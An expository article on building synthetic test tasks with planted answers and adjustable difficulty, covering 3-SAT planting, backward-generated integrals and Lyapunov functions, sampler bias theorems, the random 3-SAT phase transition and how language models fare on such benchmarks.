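# Synthetic Tasks with Planted Ground Truth at Adjustable Difficulty

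## Tests whose answer the designer knows in advance

A planted task is a test item, generated by a program or simulator, whose correct answer the designer knows however hard the item is to solve. Before anyone attempts the task, the designer either builds in this answer, called the planted ground truth, or computes it from information the solver doesn't have. Researchers use planted tasks to test algorithms, statistical methods, people and, increasingly, AI systems. Most planted tasks also have a setting, such as size or noise, that the designer can adjust to make items harder or easier.

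Experts usually write the answer key for a test, which works as long as they know more than the test taker. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) call the situation where they no longer do the post-comprehension regime. Any of four conditions is enough for it: people cannot reliably write questions hard enough for the best systems, cannot in practice verify a reference answer that a model proposes, cannot judge a complex solution as a whole, or cannot tell a hard question from an ambiguous one. Under the last condition, when a strong system misses an item, the examiner does not know whether the system or the item is at fault.

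In 2026, Epoch AI found errors in many of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the right field several hours. On 11 May, a notice on the benchmark's page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags looked valid. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* says the corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of problems. The changelog lists 135 corrections and 12 removals out of 350 problems. Publishing problems had not reliably exposed errors either. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recounts that the first public example problem made no sense as stated, and that apparently nobody had reported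 it before the post's author did. The mathematician who wrote the problem confirmed the mistake.

Experts had vetted the problems but missed errors in two out of five, and the review that caught them relied on the kind of AI system that the benchmark exists to grade. This does not show that the AI systems knew more mathematics than the people who wrote the problems. Errors in a benchmark also distort the top of the scale. If a tenth of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect solver scores about 90%, and a weaker one that shares the examiners' mistakes can score higher.

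Grading written proofs by hand introduces another kind of uncertainty. Scientific American reported on a trial by a group called First Proof, whose graders counted an AI system's proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to fix. Some answers were borderline, so the final scores remained slightly uncertain. Experts are also expensive. *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) reports a $500,000 prize pool for the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist knowledge.

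Setting only problems that one can solve oneself is an old practice. Henniger and Poesia recount that mathematicians in sixteenth-century Italy made their names in public duels, where each side posed problems it could solve and hoped the other could not. Niccolò Tartaglia beat Antonio Maria Fior in one of these duels with a general method for cubic equations, when no such method was public. The theory came much later, when computer scientists in the 1970s began to study which problems are hard on typical inputs, partly because cryptography needs such problems. Leonid Levin gave the subject its basic definitions in 1986.

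### Three ways to know an answer beforehand

The most direct way to know the answers in advance is forward generation, which means drawing a problem and then solving it with a trusted method. *SPARK* (2026) uses 4,500 such items, including chains of logical rules mixed with distracting facts and shortest-path questions about graphs. Deterministic solvers supply every answer, and longer chains, more distractors and larger graphs make the items harder. *VeRA* (2026) applies the same idea to existing test questions. A language model turns each question into a template, a program that draws valid inputs and a program that computes the answer, so the model never has to solve the harder variants it writes. Fresh variants also expose memorised questions. Across 16 frontier models, accuracy on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, fell from 84.46% on the published versions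 to 70.25% on new ones. The examiner must now trust the code, and a bug in the solver corrupts every item that passes through it.

Forward generation works only on problems that the trusted method can solve, but a designer can extend it by hiding information from the solver. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Merlin-Bench, a set of 100 cases in which an AI agent must prove its answer to a checking program. For each problem, the designers looked for a special structure that makes an otherwise intractable problem easy, built instances with that structure, and hid both the structure and the method that exploits it. They included a case only if GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, completed the proof within ten minutes when given the hidden information and the reference solution. Without them, the same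 model passed an average of 62 of the 100 cases over three runs. Part of the gap may come from including only cases the model had already completed, but most of it presumably reflects how much the hidden information helps.

In backward generation, the designer first draws a solution and then constructs a problem that it solves. A familiar example is multiplying two large primes and asking for the factors. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a version for exam questions, in which an AI agent writes the chain of reasoning before the question. A second agent then only has to confirm that each step is valid and that the answer follows, which is easier than solving the question from scratch. A deeper or wider network of steps gives a more complex problem. The designer may be unable to solve the resulting problem without the record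 of how it was made. The method also introduces bias, because problems constructed from solutions are not a representative sample of all problems.

The remaining way to know the answer in advance is to simulate data from recorded rules. *InfiniteScienceGym* (Bentham and Srikumar, 2026) generates simulated research projects, with folders and data files, and keeps the function behind every dependent variable. A question generator with access to the simulator then produces questions and computes the exact answers. One question, for instance, is to find the median residual glucose in the fermentation runs that meet five conditions. The generator can also produce questions that the data cannot answer, for example because no rows meet all five conditions, and the correct response is then to decline. GPT-5.4, the best of the five models in the study, scored 49.2%.

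The known answer applies to the formal question, though, and may be wrong once the question is reworded. When Bentham and Srikumar had language models rephrase the questions as a researcher might ask them, GPT-5.4's accuracy ranged from 39.1% to 48.0%, depending on which model did the rephrasing. They found that the quality of the paraphrases varied a good deal, so some of the recorded errors may be sensible answers to questions whose meaning had changed. Tests that use formal proof have the same weakness. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a test that uses Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, with the condition that the problem statement must first be formalized correctly.

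### A worked example

In 3-SAT, the task is to set true/false variables so that every clause of three literals contains at least one true literal. A literal is a variable or its negation. For example, a designer can choose a secret assignment for four variables in which A and D are true and B and C are false.

Now write the clauses. For each one, pick three of the variables at random and flip a coin for each to decide whether to negate it. There are eight ways for the coins to fall, and exactly one of them gives a clause that the secret assignment makes false. If that one turns up, throw the clause away and draw again. Six clauses that survive are:

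1. A or B or C
2. not A or not B or D
3. B or not C or D
4. not B or C or not D
5. A or not B or not C
6. not A or not C or not D

Suppose the designer gives solvers these six clauses but withholds the planted assignment. One solver returns "all four true". This satisfies clauses 1 to 5 but fails clause 6, which needs at least one of A, C and D to be false. A second solver returns A false, B false, C true and D true. This answer differs from the planted assignment but is correct, because C makes clause 1 true, "not A" makes clauses 2 and 6 true, D makes clause 3 true, and "not B" makes clauses 4 and 5 true.

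The six clauses are an instance, one concrete problem, and the procedure that drew them is a generator. A computer running the generator would replace the coin flips with numbers computed from a seed, so the same seed would always give the same instance. The procedure that checked the clauses one by one is a verifier, and the numbers of variables and clauses are difficulty parameters. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) defines the generator and verifier as functions. The generator G(θ, r) takes the parameter settings θ and a seed r and returns an instance p. The verifier V(s, p) equals 1 if s solves p, and 0 otherwise. Four variables have only 16 possible assignments, few enough for anyone to try them all, while 50 variables have about a million billion. Checking an answer still takes a single pass through the clauses.

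### What planting does not guarantee

A planted assignment guarantees that the instance has a solution and that the designer knows it. A verifier alone does not guarantee this. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of open problems whose answers nobody knows, though a program can recognise a good one. Solving such a problem is a discovery, but a failure is hard to interpret because the solution may be out of everyone's reach or may not exist. When a solver fails on a planted instance, it has missed a solution that certainly exists.

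A puzzle can have correct answers besides the planted one. Each of the six clauses rules out two of the 16 assignments, with no overlap, so four remain. A verifier that accepted only the planted assignment would reject the other three. Adding three more clauses (not A or B or D; A or B or not C; A or not B or D) would leave the planted assignment as the only solution, but it would also change the ratio of clauses to variables, which affects how hard the instance is. Henniger and Poesia avoid the problem by writing each puzzle as a small program and accepting any input for which the program returns "true". Srivastava and colleagues have a solver list every solution in advance, which is practical only while instances are small.

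AI agents have trouble writing checks that accept all correct answers. In *VerifierBench* (2026), agents wrote verifiers from the information available for solving a task. In all 36 configurations, the verifiers accepted valid solutions less reliably than they rejected invalid ones. Most of the false rejections in the records examined came from verifiers that rejected every case of their task.

A known answer does not make a task realistic either. Bentham and Srikumar showed their simulated projects to 19 domain experts, who found them plausible down to the file names and the values in the tables. This is evidence that the projects look real, but it does not show whether scores on such tasks carry over to the conditions of real work, which is their ecological validity.

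### Worst-case and average-case hardness

Planting does not make an instance hard either, and the terms of complexity theory can be misleading here. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A problem is NP-hard, as 3-SAT is, if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, but nobody has proved it. This is the question of whether P equals NP. Small changes in a problem's rules can greatly affect its difficulty. If each clause has two literals instead of three, a solver needs only time proportional to the length of the formula, as Shu and colleagues note.

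NP-hardness is a worst-case property. If P and NP differ, every fast method fails on some instances of an NP-hard problem, but not necessarily on those a particular generator produces. The satisfiability items in BeyondBench's "NP-complete" suite have three to eight variables, so a program can try every assignment, at most 256, in an instant. The suite also includes matrix-chain multiplication, the problem of finding the order for multiplying a row of matrices that takes the fewest operations, even though Srivastava and colleagues check those answers with dynamic programming, a standard fast technique. NP-hardness therefore cannot explain the failures of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model of 2025, which averaged 56.21% on this suite.

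A test designer wants average-case hardness, meaning that typical instances from the generator are hard. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, treat this as a property of a problem paired with a probability distribution over its inputs. For a planted task, the generator determines that distribution, so the same problem can be hard under one generator and easy under another.

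Average running time is a poor measure of a method's typical speed because it can depend too heavily on the machine. Suppose that a method takes n² steps on every input of length n except one, on which it takes 2ⁿ steps. As there are 2ⁿ inputs, the average stays small. On a slower kind of machine that squares every running time, the one bad input takes 2²ⁿ steps, and the average becomes exponential although the problem hasn't changed. The median is also a poor measure, since a method can be hopelessly slow on 30% of inputs and still have a fast median. Levin's definition, in the form that Bogdanov and Trevisan give, counts a method as fast on average if, for some constant c > 0, the probability that it needs more than T steps on an input of length n is at most p(n)/Tᶜ, where p is a polynomial. Slow inputs may exist, but the slower they are, the rarer they must be. Impagliazzo (1995) concludes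 in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* that if a problem is easy in this sense, a test setter who looks for hard instances by drawing at random has at most a polynomial advantage over the solver.

A problem that is hard on average is also hard in the worst case, but nobody knows whether P ≠ NP implies that some problem in NP is hard on average. Bogdanov and Trevisan review results showing that certain proof techniques cannot settle this question. *Algorithmic Applications of Hypergraph and Partition Containers* (2022) shows that many central NP-complete problems become easier on inputs that are somewhat regular, so for many natural distributions the typical instance takes exponentially less work than the worst one. *Rethinking Heuristica* (2024), a blog post replying to Impagliazzo, points out that programs now solve many NP problems in practice while cryptography remains unbroken.

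Planting requires more than average-case hardness because the designer must also know the answer. Impagliazzo explains the difference with an invented story in which Professor Grouse, the young Gauss's teacher, tries to humiliate him with problems that Gauss cannot solve but whose answers Grouse can present. In Pessiland, one of Impagliazzo's possible worlds, Grouse can easily generate problems that Gauss cannot solve, but he can never generate one together with its solution. Such a generator would turn random bits into a problem and an answer. If Gauss can work backwards from the problem to bits that produce it, he can rerun the generator on those bits and get a solution.

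Grouse therefore needs a one-way function f, which is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. He picks x, computes y = f(x), and asks for any x′ with f(x′) = y. No one has proved that one-way functions exist. Cryptographers assume that they do, and anyone who claims that a generator's planted instances are hard for every efficient method must assume so too. A designer who only wants instances that are hard for present-day solvers and AI systems doesn't need this assumption, but must run solvers on each generator's instances, at each setting, to measure how hard they are.

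## Building problems backward from their solutions, and the bias this brings

Backward generation suits problems that are hard to solve but easy to run in reverse, and integration is the standard example. Integrating a function f means finding a function F whose derivative is f. This takes a search that may fail, because some integrals, such as those of exp(x²) and log(log x), cannot be written in terms of the usual functions. Differentiating a formula only requires applying fixed rules and always succeeds, so a designer can produce solved integrals by drawing F at random, differentiating it and setting the derivative as the problem.

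In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) used this method to produce training data for a transformer, the type of neural network that underlies language models. They also built two other generators for the same task, which makes it possible to isolate the effect of the choice of generator.

### Three ways to produce solved integrals

For forward generation, Lample and Charton drew random functions with up to 15 operators and kept only those that SymPy, a free computer algebra system, could integrate. This leaves a representative sample of the problems SymPy can solve. Many of these problems are shorter than their solutions. For instance, the integral of x(x + 4)/(x + 2) is x²/2 + 2x − 4 log(x + 2).

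Backward generation doesn't need a program that can integrate. If the designer draws F = x tan(eˣ/x), differentiation gives the problem

tan(eˣ/x) + (x − 1)eˣ / (x cos²(eˣ/x)),

which looks forbidding but has a very short answer. This imbalance is typical. Differentiating a function nested inside other functions adds a factor for each layer, so sin(sin(sin(sin x))) becomes cos(sin(sin(sin x))) · cos(sin(sin x)) · cos(sin x) · cos x. Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, notes that the derivative of an expression of size n usually has a length of at least the order of n².

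The backward generator therefore almost never produces a short problem with a long answer. The integral of x³ sin x is −x³ cos x + 3x² sin x + 6x cos x − 6 sin x, and a random draw is very unlikely to produce that exact combination of 15 operators. The integral of x¹⁰ sin x has eleven terms, more than the generator's limit allows.

To reach such problems, Lample and Charton used integration by parts. They drew two functions F and G and computed their derivatives f and g. The rule is

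∫Fg = FG − ∫fG,

so if the collection already contains the integral of fG, the designer gets the integral of Fg for free. Take F = x and G = sin x. Then fG is sin x, whose integral is −cos x, and the rule gives x sin x + cos x as the integral of x cos x. That new pair in turn yields the integral of x² sin x, and so on up the powers.

The three collections differ in the lengths of their problems and answers. Forward problems average 19 symbols and their answers 50, while backward problems average 70 symbols and their answers 21. Problems generated by integration by parts average 18 symbols and their answers 26.

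Some problems are missing from all three. Backward generation could in principle reach every function that has an elementary integral, since each is the derivative of an elementary function, but the details of the generator rule many of them out. Davis's example is sin²(u) + cos²(u), where u is e to the power eˣ. The expression equals 1, so its integral is x. A backward generator that simplifies its derivatives would record only the 1, and a forward generator would have to draw the two matching halves by chance. The generators also use a single variable and no symbolic constants, so 1/(x² + a²), a standard exercise in calculus courses, never appears. Davis adds that the corpus would not contain the sum of a typical forward problem and a typical backward one.

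### Training on one generator and testing on another

Lample and Charton trained the same transformer on different mixtures and tested each version on 5,000 new problems from every generator. The table gives the percentage solved, counting a problem as solved if any of the model's 50 best candidate answers was correct. A program checked each candidate by differentiating it.

| Training data | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
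|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
| Backward | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

The model that scored 99.7% on backward problems failed on simple functions such as x⁵ sin x. A designer who had only the backward generator would have seen only the high score and might have concluded that the model could integrate. Lample and Charton explain that the model had learned that integrating makes expressions shorter, which is usually true of backward problems but usually false of forward ones.

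The bias also affects solvers that never trained on the data. SymPy solves every forward problem by construction, but only about 30% of the backward ones. This matters for the work's most widely quoted result, which compares the transformer with commercial algebra systems on 500 backward problems. The transformer's first answer was correct on 98.4%, against 84.0% for Mathematica with a 30-second limit, 67.4% for Maple and 65.2% for Matlab. Davis accepts the figures but thinks the claim is much overstated. In his view, they show that the model is very good at integrating extremely long expressions that happen to have much shorter integrals, a special class of problem that the makers of algebra systems had little reason to care about.

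Backward generation can make a problem hard through the way it writes the expression, as it did with one problem that Mathematica missed. The planted answer was arcsin(4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²). Its derivative contains the square root of 1 − (4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²)², but the generator had multiplied out the square, leaving a polynomial of degree eight under the root. Mathematica solved the problem once Lample and Charton restored the squared form. Their model had solved it in the expanded form, which Mathematica could not do.

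*A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026) raises another objection, that the comparison counts running out of time and giving a wrong answer as the same kind of failure. Time limits explain little of the gap. In Lample and Charton's breakdown, Mathematica ran out of time on 3.2% of the problems. Even if it had been given three minutes per problem and had solved every one that still timed out, its score would have risen only to 86.2%. Wrong answers matter more. Most complicated functions have no elementary integral, but the transformer returns an answer regardless. Davis expects that it would be wrong on nearly all random integrands, while Mathematica would presumably give up. A test made only by backward generation cannot reveal this difference because all its problems have solutions. Unanswerable items, like those that Bentham and Srikumar put into their simulated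 research projects, would have to come from another generator.

### Small changes that expose a model

Mixing the three generators raised every score in the table above 94%, but the resulting model still failed on problems close to those it had already solved. In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) found that the model trained on all three integrated 26x⁴² correctly but not 88x⁴². When they varied the coefficient of x⁴² between 1 and 100, the model's first answer was wrong 45.5% of the time, and for functions of the form k₁ cos(k₂x) it was wrong 28.2% of the time. These coefficients were typical of the training data, where 99.4% of the positive integers in a sample lay in the same range.

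The model had more trouble with sums. It could integrate x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ separately but not x²⁰⁹ + x⁷⁶⁴, even though the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals. Across 1,000 sums of two such powers, each of which it could integrate alone, its first answer was wrong 84.9% of the time. It also failed on 79.2% of sums of four validation problems that it had solved individually, with the sums kept within the lengths seen in training. Increasing the number of operators from the training limit of 15 to 35 raised the failure rate from 1.6% to 59.2%. Welleck and colleagues counted a case as a success whenever the checking program ran out of time, so the true rates may be higher.

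The ordinary test set missed all this because it came from the same generators as the training data. It contained few problems of any one type, and the same lengths and numbers were common in both sets. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) also criticizes these generators for producing test expressions far too similar to those in the training data. Davis suspected, but did not test, that a model may learn to rely on a subtler cue, the fixed order in which a program writes the factors when it differentiates a nested function.

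### Lyapunov functions: problems that no solver can label

The best defence of backward generation is that for some problems a designer has no other way to get answers. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, chose one from the study of stability. A dynamical system specifies how a set of quantities x changes over time, written ẋ = f(x). It is stable around the origin if every trajectory that starts close enough to the origin stays close. In 1892 Aleksandr Lyapunov proved that a system is stable if it has a function V that is zero at the origin, positive everywhere else, grows without limit far away, and satisfies

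∇V(x) · f(x) ≤ 0.

Here ∇V is the gradient, the direction in which V rises fastest, so the condition means that V never increases as the system moves. Nobody has a general method for finding V. For small polynomial systems, programs can search for a V built from sums of squares, but they are slow and miss many stable systems.

Alfarano and colleagues drew V first and then built a system for which it works. The obvious choice is f = −∇V, which makes the system run straight downhill. This would satisfy the condition, but a solver could then recover V by integrating f, a much easier task than the intended one. They therefore took three further steps:

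1. They multiplied each component of −∇V by a random function that is never negative, so the system still never climbs but no longer follows the steepest path.
2. They added random motion at right angles to ∇V, which leaves the height V unchanged.
3. They simplified the resulting equations to remove traces of the construction.

The second step can still reveal the answer. A standard method for computing directions at right angles to ∇V leaves the length of ∇V as a divisor in the equations, and a model could work back from it to V. Alfarano and colleagues chose simpler directions that avoid this divisor. They illustrate the same danger with polynomials. The roots 3, 5 and 7 are easy to read from 2(X² + 1)(X − 3)(X − 5)(X − 7) but not from its expanded form, 2X⁵ − 30X⁴ + 144X³ − 240X² + 142X − 210.

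Alfarano and colleagues trained a transformer on a million backward-generated polynomial systems. Its first answer was a correct Lyapunov function for 99% of new systems from the same generator. For a harder test, they drew systems at random and kept those that a conventional solver could solve. The model solved 73% of these, counting any correct answer among 50 candidates. They argue that a model that had only learned to undo the generator would have scored close to zero. That seems right, although the drop from 99% shows that the distribution still mattered.

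Adding a few forward-solved examples to the training data had a surprisingly large effect. The examples came from an easier, related task, finding barrier functions, where V may also be zero away from the origin. With no such examples in training, the model solved 35% of barrier problems. With 30 among a million it solved 61%, and with 300 it solved 89%. The same 300 examples raised its score on the forward-generated Lyapunov problems from 73% to 83%. Since so few examples are unlikely to have taught the model much new mathematics, it probably already had most of the needed ability and learned from them what the other kind of problem looks like.

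Alfarano and colleagues then tried random systems that nobody had solved, after removing those that a simple check showed to be unstable. On polynomial systems with two to five equations, the model trained on the mixture found a Lyapunov function for 10.1%, against 2.1% for the best of the existing tools they ran. On non-polynomial systems, a model whose training also included non-polynomial examples succeeded on 12.7%, against 3.5%. Nobody knows how many of these systems are stable, so the share of solvable problems the models solved is also unknown. Neither this uncertainty nor any bias in the training data affects the individual discoveries, because separate programs checked each answer, though for the non-polynomial systems the formal check covers only a chosen region around the origin. The comparison with people is weaker evidence, because the 25 first-year master's students each had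 only 30 minutes for three systems. They solved 9.33% of the problems, against 84% for the model.

### Why a fast sampler cannot produce NP-hard problems

Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, proved that for one large class of problems, even a careful designer cannot remove all the bias from a generator. Their theorem concerns yes-or-no questions, such as whether a formula has a satisfying assignment. A sampler is a randomised program that outputs an instance w with its correct label, and it must be able to produce both "yes" and "no" instances. It is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, the same standard of speed that defines NP.

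The proof uses certificates, short pieces of evidence that a program can check quickly. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate, and in coNP if every "no" has one. A satisfying assignment certifies that a formula is satisfiable, but nobody knows of a short certificate that works for every unsatisfiable formula. Most computer scientists believe that NP and coNP differ. The argument then runs as follows:

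1. An efficient sampler has time to use only a limited number of random bits, so the string z of bits behind any instance w is short.
2. Suppose the sampler labelled w "yes". Anyone who has z can rerun the sampler on those bits and confirm that it outputs w with that label. So z is a certificate for "yes".
3. If the label was "no", the same check makes z a certificate for "no".
4. The problem, restricted to instances that the sampler can produce, therefore has short certificates for both answers and belongs to both NP and coNP.
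5. If this restricted problem were NP-hard, a fast program could translate every problem in NP into it. Each "no" answer to those problems would then inherit a certificate from its translation, and NP would equal coNP.

Unless NP equals coNP, the sampled problem is not NP-hard, even if the designer started from one that is. Therefore, no efficient sampler can produce every instance of an NP-hard problem with its label. The proof doesn't depend on how the sampler works, so it covers backward generation, forward generation with a fast solver, and the common practice of solving a few instances and rewriting them into many more.

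How much easier the sampled problem becomes depends on the sampler. Yehuda and colleagues give the example of finding a large clique, a set of points in a network that are all connected to one another. The general problem is NP-complete, but a fast method exists if the sampler produces only networks that can be drawn without crossing lines. They also construct an artificial NP-hard problem where, for any efficient sampler, the first bit of a long instance reveals the label with high probability.

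### What the theorem leaves open

Sampled problems can still be hard, and Yehuda and colleagues note that they need not be trivial. The certificate exists, but the solver may be unable to find it. One example is deciding whether a number N has a factor greater than 1 and smaller than k. The full list of N's prime factors settles the question either way, and a program can quickly check that the numbers on the list are prime and multiply to N. Both answers therefore have short certificates, yet nobody has published a fast method for finding the answer on ordinary computers, and much of cryptography relies on numbers that are hard to factor. NP-hardness concerns only the worst instances, so a sampled problem can lose it and still be hard on typical ones.

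Many planted tasks also fall outside the theorem because they contain only "yes" instances. The 3-SAT generator that draws only clauses satisfied by a secret assignment can produce every satisfiable formula, though not with equal probability. Yehuda and colleagues note that it is an open question whether every problem in NP has an efficient sampler that reaches all its "yes" instances. The theorem also limits only efficient samplers. A designer who needs millions of labelled examples for training has to use one, but someone who needs 500 test items may be able to use a slow solver instead.

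### Reducing the bias in practice

In *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined forward and backward generation to train a small language model to turn business problems written in English into mathematical models of decisions over time. They generated 113,000 examples from an initial 91. In their forward method, a language model writes a problem and then solves it, and no tool can confirm the answer. In their backward method, it starts from a solution and writes a problem to fit. Backward generation worked better when they could make only a few examples, because its answers were more reliable. As the collection grew, forward generation became more valuable for the variety it added.

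Differentiation always produces a correct example, but a language model that writes a story around a known solution may write one with a different solution. Zhou and colleagues therefore had a model solve each new problem independently, compare its result with the planted one and revise its reasoning over several rounds when the two disagreed. This recovered 20.8% of the examples they would otherwise have discarded.

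It helps to compare what generators produce before mixing them. Anyone who compared the lengths of Lample and Charton's problems and answers would have seen that the forward and backward sets were different tests. The default distribution can also be a poor choice. In Charton (2022), *What is my math transformer doing?*, transformers learned to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, which describe how a matrix stretches space. A model trained on the most common kind of random matrix solved every test matrix of that kind, but only 0% to 39% of matrices whose eigenvalues followed six other distributions. A model trained on matrices with more frequent extreme eigenvalues solved all seven kinds. When Charton repeated the experiment with 8 × 8 matrices, the model trained on more frequent extreme eigenvalues still scored at least 97% on every kind.

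Such a comparison covers only the distributions the designer thought of, so a test also needs problems from an independent source. Zhou and colleagues tested on 132 problems based on textbook exercises. When instances are small, a designer can instead list all of them. Yehuda and colleagues did this for a database problem, deciding whether the results of one query always contain those of another. They labelled a small set of query pairs with a theorem prover and rewrote each pair 99 times in ways that preserve the answer. A neural network trained on such data scored 94.2% on new pairs made in the same way. They then had a solver label all 537,477,120 pairs of a small fixed size. The network's accuracy fell on this set, where always answering "no" would have scored above 90%. It fell further on a balanced sample of larger pairs that they drew directly, without rewriting.

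## Random constraint puzzles and the density at which they become hard

Random 3-SAT uses the generator from the worked example without the secret assignment. The designer fixes the number of variables n and the number of clauses m, draws the clauses with random variables and signs, and keeps all of them, so the formula may or may not have a solution. The designer then runs a SAT solver, which either returns a satisfying assignment or proves that none exists. This is forward generation, with the solver as the trusted method.

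A typical solver picks a variable, guesses its value and follows the consequences. If two of the literals in a clause are false, the third must be true, and this forced value may force others. When forced values contradict each other, which is called a conflict, the solver goes back to change an earlier guess and records a new clause that keeps it from repeating the mistake. If every line of guesses ends in a conflict, the formula is unsatisfiable. The number of guesses or conflicts is a common measure of how much computation the solver needed.

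### The transition near 4.267

The main difficulty parameter, apart from n, is the clause density m/n. As density rises, random formulas go from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable. The change is abrupt in large formulas, so researchers call it a phase transition. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, trace the observation to experiments that Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor published in 1991.

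A method from statistical physics predicts, but does not prove, that the transition lies near a density of 4.267. Friedgut showed that the transition becomes narrower as n grows, but nobody has proved for 3-SAT that its location settles at a fixed value. Ding, Sly and Sun proved that it does for formulas with sufficiently long clauses. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (2026) claims a proof that large formulas at a density of 4.268 almost certainly have no solution. If the proof is correct, the transition cannot lie noticeably above the predicted value, but it could lie below it.

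Solvers do the most work around the same density. When there are few clauses, so many assignments work that a solver can guess carelessly and still find one. When there are many, each guess forces other values, so a wrong guess leads to a conflict within a few steps. In between, solutions are rare or absent, but a wrong guess may cause no conflict until the solver has set many more variables. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) show that for formulas with 75 variables, the median number of guesses the solver MiniSat needed was highest near a density of 4.26.

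The peak in difficulty combines results from satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. According to *Microscopic Structure of Random 3-SAT* (2026), satisfiable formulas become harder but rarer as the density rises, while unsatisfiable ones become easier but more common. Unsatisfiable formulas are usually harder at the transition because the solver has to rule out every possibility, and all the solvers compared in *Dsat* (2026) generally took longer on them. Keeping only the satisfiable formulas therefore makes a different test from keeping both kinds.

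Some formulas are harder than random formulas of the same size at the transition. *Hard Instances on Demand* (2026) describes a program that searches for formulas on which a group of three solvers is slow. The group needed 0.94 seconds for a random formula at the transition and 12.0 seconds for the worst formula the search found. A fourth solver, built on a different principle, solved that worst formula in under a second, so solving time depends on the solver as well as the formula.

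### Why the average number of solutions misleads

A designer might hope to predict satisfiability without running a solver, by calculating how many solutions a random formula has on average. Take n = 20 and m = 85, a density of 4.25. Any given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, and all 85 clauses with probability (7/8)⁸⁵, about 1 in 85,000. There are 2²⁰ assignments, or 1,048,576, so the average number of solutions is

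2²⁰ × (7/8)⁸⁵ ≈ 12.

Roughly a third of formulas at this size have no solution, so the others must have about 18 on average, and some have far more. The unsolvable share reaches a half at a slightly higher density, because small formulas become mostly unsolvable at higher densities than large ones.

The numbers are so uneven because solutions come in groups. Flipping one variable in a satisfying assignment breaks a clause only if that variable supplied the clause's only true literal. A given clause contains the variable with probability 3/20, and if it does, the variable's literal is the only true one with probability 1/7. The chance that the flip breaks none of the 85 clauses is therefore (1 − 3/140)⁸⁵, or about 16%. On average, about three of the 20 variables can be flipped individually without breaking a clause, so a formula that has one solution usually has several.

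The average number of solutions becomes more misleading as formulas grow. With 75 variables and 320 clauses, it is about 10,000, even though a large share of such formulas have no solution. It falls below one only when the density passes 5.19, the value of log 2 / log(8/7). The probability that a formula has any solution cannot exceed the average number of solutions, so the calculation proves that large formulas above 5.19 are almost always unsatisfiable. However, this bound is nearly one unit above the density where formulas change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable.

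The uneven numbers of solutions also affect generators that plant a secret assignment. These generators produce each formula with probability proportional to its number of solutions, so a formula with 100 solutions appears 100 times as often as a formula with one. Planted formulas therefore tend to have more solutions than satisfiable formulas drawn at random, which is one of the biases that quiet planting is meant to reduce.

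### What "hard" means in a small formula

The transition is sharp only in large formulas. In small ones, the share of satisfiable formulas falls gradually over a wide range of densities. Zhang and colleagues note that the halfway point, where half the formulas are satisfiable, depends on n and on how the generator draws clauses. Designers who want equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable items should therefore measure the halfway point at the size they plan to use instead of copying 4.267 from the literature. *Dsat* measured the transitions for variables with more than two values, using at least 500 formulas to locate each one.

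Small formulas are also easy for a computer at any density. A program can try all the assignments of a 20-variable formula in about a second, and a 10-variable formula has only 1,024. In the "hard" region at these sizes, few assignments work, so a guessed assignment will probably fail, and neither "satisfiable" nor "unsatisfiable" is a safe guess. A language model could score badly there for either reason, even if it never searches.

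### The first tests of language models

*Can Large Language Models Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2024) was among the first studies to test language models across the transition. It used about 6,000 formulas from a generated set of 60,000, which had up to 10 variables and densities between 1 and 11. MiniSat labelled 39,909 of the full set satisfiable. In one version of the test, the model saw the bare clauses. In another, each variable was a dish and each clause was a diner who liked some dishes and disliked others, and the model had to choose which dishes to order so that at least one of each diner's preferences was met. The model had to say whether a solution existed in the decision task, and also provide one in the search task.

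GPT-4 Turbo did well at low and high densities, but its accuracy on the search task fell to about 10% in between. The older models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, also did poorly at high densities, where the correct answer is almost always that no order can satisfy everyone. Hazra and colleagues concluded that language models were incapable of true reasoning.

A year later they revised this view. On about 5,000 formulas of the same sizes, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 again fell to about 10% in the middle region. DeepSeek R1, which writes out long reasoning before answering, did better in the middle region than the others did in the easy ones. Its reasoning resembled a solver's search, with guesses, forced values and returns to earlier choices. It often failed because it missed a detail, such as checking only 47 of 48 clauses, or because it stopped before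 finishing the search.

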